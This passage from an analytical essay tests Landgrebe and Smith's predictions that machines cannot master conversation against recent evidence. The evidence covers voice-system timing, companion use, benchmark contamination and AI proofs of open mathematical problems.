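The third criterion requires speech, where timing matters as much as wording. Older voice systems wait until the user falls silent before replying. Newer "full-duplex" systems listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI released one, GPT-Live-1, in July 2026 and made it the default voice model for paying ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), it can follow pauses and interruptions and decide from moment to moment whether to speak. OpenAI opened it to outside developers in September (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

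Landgrebe and Smith singled out pauses as a problem that machines could not solve. A silence may mean that the other person is thinking, is annoyed, is looking at a phone or wants to end the conversation, and how long it should last depends on whether the setting is, say, a cocktail party or a remembrance dinner. They argued that judging a pause takes a lifetime of experience and an intention of one's own.

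In *People Making Conversation*, Bastani and Modarressi (2026) tested this ability on recordings of 176 unscripted conversations. They chose moments when a speaker paused and the listener stayed silent, then put a voice system in the listener's place. OpenAI's GPT Realtime, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and xAI's Grok Voice, all using detectors that respond to silence, kept quiet at no more than 2% of these pauses. When the systems didn't talk during the pause itself, it was often only because they were slow. Grok, for example, usually started talking after the speaker had resumed.

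Two full-duplex models did better. PersonaPlex stayed silent at 22% of the pauses and Moshi at 39%, but both had trouble stopping once they started talking. Bastani and Modarressi chose pauses that might prompt a system to speak, and did not test GPT-Live. A different detector also changed GPT Realtime's timing, but the model still eventually spoke at 95% of the pauses.

Other results show how hard it is to balance listening and speaking. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) explains that Full-Duplex-Bench tests whether a system responds when the user finishes or interrupts, but stays silent when the user merely pauses. *D2* (2026) reports a model that responded to 99.5% of interruptions, in 0.4 seconds on average, but stayed silent during only 21.3% of pauses. Another model, BayLing-Duplex, stayed silent during 72.2% of pauses and responded to every interruption, but took more than five seconds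 to respond.

Voice systems also have trouble with memory. When Bastani and Modarressi asked about facts mentioned no more than two minutes earlier, the commercial systems answered 41% to 60% of the questions correctly, even though they had received the earlier conversation as text. The full-duplex models, which had received it as audio, answered 17% to 22% correctly. An ordinary text model answered 97% correctly from the transcript, though a different judge marked its answers.

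Li and colleagues ran a spoken version of the Turing test in 2025. They recorded people talking to nine voice systems, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds, and collected 2,968 judgements from 397 listeners. The listeners judged the systems to be human in 7% to 31% of cases, and real people to be human in 87% of cases in English and 70% in Chinese.

The systems came close to people in logical coherence and in remembering what had been said, but their even rhythm, weak emotional expression and assistant-like manner revealed them as machines. They failed even though the researchers had evened out the pauses and removed many human conversations with interruptions, which hid some of the systems' timing problems. Developers have since released better voices, but the spoken results available so far support Landgrebe and Smith much more than the typed ones do.

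### Seeing the other person

The fourth criterion concerns sight. In 2019, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that machines did not interpret visual input at all. That is no longer true of chatbots. OpenAI added live video to ChatGPT's voice mode in December 2024, so users could point a phone camera at something and talk about it.

But Thurrott (2026) reported that when GPT-Live appeared, ChatGPT users who wanted video or screen sharing still had to use the older voice models, which wait for the user to finish before responding, so they could not yet have video and natural timing together. Describing what a camera shows is also easier than noticing from someone's face that a joke has hurt them. The criterion requires a system to respond to such cues throughout a conversation, and a video feature alone does not show that it can.

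### Companions and customer service

Microsoft researchers had written that the chatbot XiaoIce had communicated with more than 660 million people and formed long-term relationships with many of them. Landgrebe and Smith predicted in response that "any sane user" would find such chatbots too bland and incoherent for a long-term relationship.

Many people now use chatbots for company. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, including conversation practice, friendship and romance. The figures are stronger evidence of regular use than of lasting attachment.

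Better evidence of attachment came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Some users protested that they had lost a friend or partner, and the company quickly restored the old model for paying customers. In January 2026, when it announced GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Some people do become strongly attached to one model, then, though this may be rare.

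The word "sane" makes the prediction hard to refute, because a sceptic can always call people who use companion apps irrational. But the prediction was based on the idea that people would notice at once that they were talking to a machine and lose interest. Users of these apps generally know they are talking to a machine, and many return anyway.

Landgrebe and Smith correctly expected machines to satisfy a double-digit percentage of customer service requests in the medium term. The payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, or 2.3 million conversations. That figure is the company's own and doesn't measure how many customers were satisfied. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive said that cost-cutting had lowered quality and that the company was recruiting human agents again.

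Even so, the share was far above 10%, and Klarna's customers could write in their own words, in more than 35 languages. Landgrebe and Smith had thought customers would help the machine by speaking clearly and choosing from a fixed set of sentences.

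## Whether simulated mastery counts: the authors' reply and its critics

Landgrebe and Smith do not think the success of LLMs refutes their claims. They answer that a machine can produce the right words without meaning anything by them. In their view, such a machine only simulates mastery of language, because genuine mastery requires that the words come from understanding and intention.

### Symbols and intentions

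Landgrebe and Smith (2023) set out this reply in *Why machines do not understand*, a response to Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen who had argued in 2022 that language models can acquire meaning. They argue that a speaker intends something by the words he or she chooses, but when the words are written down, the link to that intention is lost and only a trace of it survives in their arrangement. An LLM models that arrangement, and can even capture that two words are synonyms, because synonyms turn up in similar places. But on their account, the meaning returns only when a person reads the output and interprets it.

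Landgrebe and Smith argue that anyone who calls the machine's performance "understanding" has redefined the word. They compare this to defining flying as "moving in the air", then jumping up and down and shouting that one is flying. They add that nobody says a theorem prover understands its formulas. That remark is hard to reconcile with their 2019 proposal, which relied on a theorem prover to make AI "meaningful again".

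The reply works well against anyone who infers understanding from performance alone. The philosopher Feser (2026) makes a similar point about definitions of intelligence. If we define gold as a yellowish metal, we let in pyrite, and a loose definition of intelligence lets in mimicry. An LLM can write a moving letter of condolence, and nothing in the letter could show whether anyone grieved. Other philosophers draw the line elsewhere. Eddy Chen, David Danks and two colleagues argue that LLMs already have human-level intelligence, according to Leiter (2026), in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*

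The comparison with flying helps Landgrebe and Smith less. The man who jumps is not flying, because he comes straight down again. An aeroplane has no feathers, but it stays up, and people readily extended the word "fly" to it. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport 2026) gives "fly" and "think" as examples of words whose meaning can widen, as "computer" did when it stopped meaning only a person. Whether an LLM is more like the man or the aeroplane depends partly on what it can do.

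### Søgaard's case for meaning

Søgaard distinguishes inferential meaning, which concerns relations between expressions, from referential meaning, which connects words with things. Someone who knows that buying a car implies buying a vehicle understands some inferential meaning. Landgrebe and Smith reject the distinction. They argue that the relations between words come from using words about the world when people use language, but are only syntax in machines.

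In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) objects that an LLM without inferential meaning would have to memorise every inference it makes. Most LLMs can store only a small fraction of their training text, yet they draw correct inferences about text they have never seen. He concludes that they have a world model, meaning a broad network of concepts whose relations people can recognise.

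Søgaard's evidence for referential meaning comes from comparing such networks. The vector for a single word reveals little, but the distances between vectors form a pattern. The patterns for two languages are similar enough that a program can match them and extract a bilingual dictionary without seeing any translations. Researchers have also matched language models with image models. Søgaard had earlier imagined a radio with a one-pixel camera that works out from broadcasts which colour words occur in similar contexts, then matches the pattern of those words to the colours it sees. Landgrebe and Smith answered that he had given the radio a will, and that no machine can have one.

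The dictionaries show that text preserves a good deal of information about how the world is arranged. But Landgrebe and Smith deny that a model intends anything by a word, and the dictionaries do not show that it does. Søgaard himself accepts that the boundary between syntax and inferential meaning depends on how one defines syntax. To avoid such disputes over definitions, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) drops the word "understanding" and examines specific kinds of competence with meaning.

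### Can the reply protect the 2019 claim?

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith denied that a machine could even behave as if it understood. Their 2023 reply relies on Searle's argument that machines only manipulate symbols. But in Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, the man gives perfect answers in Chinese without understanding the language. The reply may support the claim that machines do not understand, but it gives no reason to expect them to converse badly.

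Their better defence is that their 2019 claim concerned dialogue in its "full generality", and that they always expected machines to manage parts of it. In 2023 they wrote that a machine can partially emulate the mind, much as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. On this view, a convincing typed conversation is a partial success of the kind they allowed. Their four criteria also require initiative, speech and sight, where machines are still weak.

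This is a fair reading of the 2019 paper, but the prediction that most people would rapidly notice something wrong still failed in typed conversation. Partial emulation can also improve. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet reported in *Nature* in 2015 that forecasters had extended the range of skilful weather forecasts by about a day per decade without a complete model of the atmosphere. Chaos still limits how far ahead they can forecast. To show that machines will always fall short in conversation, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that a similar limit lies below human ability.

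They have made no such addition to the theory. Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, wrote that "Nothing has changed in our arguments" since before ChatGPT. Their publisher had asked for a revised and expanded edition, which appeared in 2025 and answers people who think AGI is close or already here, such as the philosopher David Chalmers and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Yet Smith's 2024 paper also listed "language production and interpretation" alongside chess and Go as tasks that narrow AI had already shown it could do. The book had called mastery of language sufficient for AGI, so he must have meant something short of mastery. The paper still described every human conversation as a complex system that no AI model can capture.

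Smith put more weight on practical knowledge, the "knowing how" that people show in skilled action but often cannot put into words. He drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who described how trainee radiologists gradually learn to see structures in an X-ray while an expert talks about them. Smith believed narrow AI would never achieve "any sort of success" in several tasks, including settling disputes, interviewing witnesses after an accident and interpreting medical scans. This was already doubtful for scans. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which covered more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI detected 29% more breast cancers than those who did not, with 44% fewer readings.

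Polanyi's argument also counts more against machines that follow explicit rules than against neural networks. Smith pointed out that English speakers pronounce the "th" in "this" and "thing" differently without knowing the rule. Speech systems learn the same difference from recordings, also without being given the rule. Smith's own favoured tools, logic and hand-built ontologies, depend much more on putting knowledge into words.

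His case was stronger for physical skills. He cited a list of tasks that the AI critic Gary Marcus had proposed for a bet with Elon Musk, including riding a mountain bike on forest trails and babysitting in an unfamiliar home. A machine's success with text is no evidence that it can do either.

### What kind of impossibility?

Rapaport says "cannot" may mean either that no currently known mathematics can model a complex system or that no mathematics ever could. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim but support only the weaker one. He compares them to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. For contrast he points to the halting problem, the task of deciding for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. Turing proved that a program able to do this would lead to a contradiction, so none can exist. Landgrebe and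 Smith offer no comparable proof. They appeal to the failure of existing methods and to the judgement of physicists such as Richard Feynman.

Rapaport also doubts that AGI would need a full model of the brain or the world. People get by with partial knowledge, and they too miss puns and misjudge emergencies. Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never demanded perfection. In their view, mathematics cannot adequately model even a parrot that solves an unfamiliar problem on its first try.

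Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, raises a related objection to the claim that people can cope with complex surroundings and computers cannot. If coping requires adequate models of those surroundings, people do not cope either, because no such models exist. If it requires less, a computer might manage it too. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the argument Simon reconstructs is faulty but deny that it is theirs. They have yet to explain why a machine would need models that people do without.

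*Why machines will still not rule the world* returned to the theory in October 2026. It accepts that a neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and so that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck". The argument has changed since 2019, when its first hurdle was that no known type of model fits a dialogue. The paper now sees the obstacle as finding the right function, and doubts that a stable one exists.

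Landgrebe and Smith also discuss the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, the physicist David Deutsch's 1985 proposal that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. They say that the principle is only a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can obtain. Both points are reasonable. But they describe their claim as the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, and say that it is compatible with simulation in principle. That claim is close to what Rapaport said they had shown.

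They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history and could not predict an open environment. But an exact simulation would not need to predict the environment, because it would talk as well as the original person, who cannot predict it either.

### From a gamble to impossibility

The formal part of the 2026 argument concerns non-ergodic processes. In such a process, the average over time along one history differs from the average over all possible histories, or does not exist. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth grows by a factor of 1.5 or shrinks by a factor of 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth rises by 5% a round:

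½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05.

But a player who keeps going wins about half the rounds, so his or her wealth changes in a typical round by a factor of

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,150, but the median player has 52 cents. A few enormous winners account for the difference.

Training reduces a model's errors on a sample of data, but the usual theory guarantees similar performance later only if the later data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour is non-ergodic, so the data a model receives in use will always differ from its training data. They conclude that good test results give "no guarantee as to future performance" and that nobody can sample human behaviour adequately.

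The first problem is that a process can be non-ergodic without any change in the distribution of its data. Suppose half the coins from a mint always land heads and the other half always land tails. This process is non-ergodic because each coin's average over time differs from the average over all coins. But the distribution never changes, and anyone who has seen a coin land once can predict every later toss. Peters's gamble is also easy to model, because its odds are fixed. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say the example does not generalise to real complex systems. Their case therefore rests on the claim that human behaviour keeps changing in ways that no model can handle.

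Human behaviour does keep changing, but a model can succeed without a guarantee that it will. A doctor who moves to another country has no mathematical guarantee of treating the patients there well, but may still do so. To prove impossibility, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that every possible model makes large errors on the new data, and they do not. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer, who thought the book rested its conclusions on "strong but leaky propositions", suggested a more modest reading, in which complexity might rule out formal safety guarantees for intelligent machines but not the machines themselves.

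### The case against benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith next attack the test scores that others cite as evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had not consistently solved. It found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, a strong sign that the benchmark's questions or answers were in their training data (benchmark contamination).

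Contamination raises scores, but tests that reject correct solutions lower them. The audit implies flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that scored 80% may have been near the highest score it could earn fairly. Landgrebe and Smith treat both as reasons to distrust high scores.

They also cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to resist contamination, on which leading models scored about 23% at its release in September 2025. They acknowledge that its tasks are harder, which explains part of the drop. Scores also rose within months, and in December OpenAI reported 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on the public part of the test.

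Their other evidence makes contamination a serious concern. When researchers hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination. LLMs that mark each other's answers also tend to favour long answers and those with impressive-looking citations.

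Leaderboards based on human votes also have problems. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. The reference list of the October 2026 paper credits the finding about private testing to an unrelated article on human cognition.

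Landgrebe and Smith concede that it would be "a mistake" to treat flawed benchmarks as proof of their thesis. The flaws also don't affect some of the best evidence against their 2019 predictions. In the Turing tests, interrogators made up their own questions, so no answer key could have leaked.

### Problems the models had not seen

Landgrebe and Smith make one forecast that others can check. They expect tests with constantly renewed material to show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Smith (2023) had made a similar point in *ChatGPT*. He wrote that each version of the model relates only to the unchanging world of its training data, and that eliminating its hallucinations would not change this.

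Taken literally, the forecast fails every day, because most long messages to a chatbot are new. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and parts of words) allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. The forecast is more interesting as a claim about new kinds of problems.

Landgrebe and Smith think *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) already made the failure obvious. In that paper, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave models puzzles of increasing difficulty. Models trained to reason at length did well up to a certain difficulty, beyond which their accuracy fell to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves to transfer a stack of disks from one peg to another, but it failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The researchers suspected that its training data contained few river-crossing puzzles of this kind.

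Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of the river puzzles had no solution, and that the largest towers required more moves than the models had room to write out (a tower of 15 disks takes 32,767). When Lawsen asked for a program that would generate the moves, the models succeeded. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that a model could solve very large river puzzles once they left out the impossible ones. It still failed on towers of about eight disks, even when it worked in stages. Models of that period clearly had trouble carrying out long procedures without a mistake, and unfamiliarity does not explain it, because the trouble persisted on a famous puzzle that the training data must cover thoroughly.

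Open problems in mathematics make a better test, because no training data can contain a proof that nobody has found. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model and reports that it used ideas from a distant field. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. The computer scientist Aaronson reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus soon afterwards settled nine more of Erdős's problems and wrote all its proofs in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify.

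OpenAI followed in the summer with solutions to ten problems whose main result had not advanced for at least a decade. According to Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per solution and published formal versions for Lean. One of the problems, Ehrhart's volume conjecture, asks how large a convex shape can be, in any number of dimensions, if its centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. Another concerned quantum games, and Aaronson recalls in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that a friend had worked on it as a student.

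OpenAI selected these successes. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's Noam Brown as saying it had tried other major problems without success, and Willison notes that the company did not say how many. The proofs therefore cannot show how reliable the model is. But one valid proof of an open problem is enough to refute a forecast that machines cannot cope with what is absent from their training data. The models' training data surely covered the methods they combined, but human mathematicians have also read about the methods they use.

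Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules, like Go, and so belongs to narrow AI. That would fit their division between logic systems and complex systems, and it would keep the proofs from counting against their claim about dialogue. But they would have to give up the general form of the forecast. The answer would also conflict with Smith's 2024 paper, which predicted that AI models would fail at the tacit side of science and gave the pure mathematician's fascination with abstract structures as an example.
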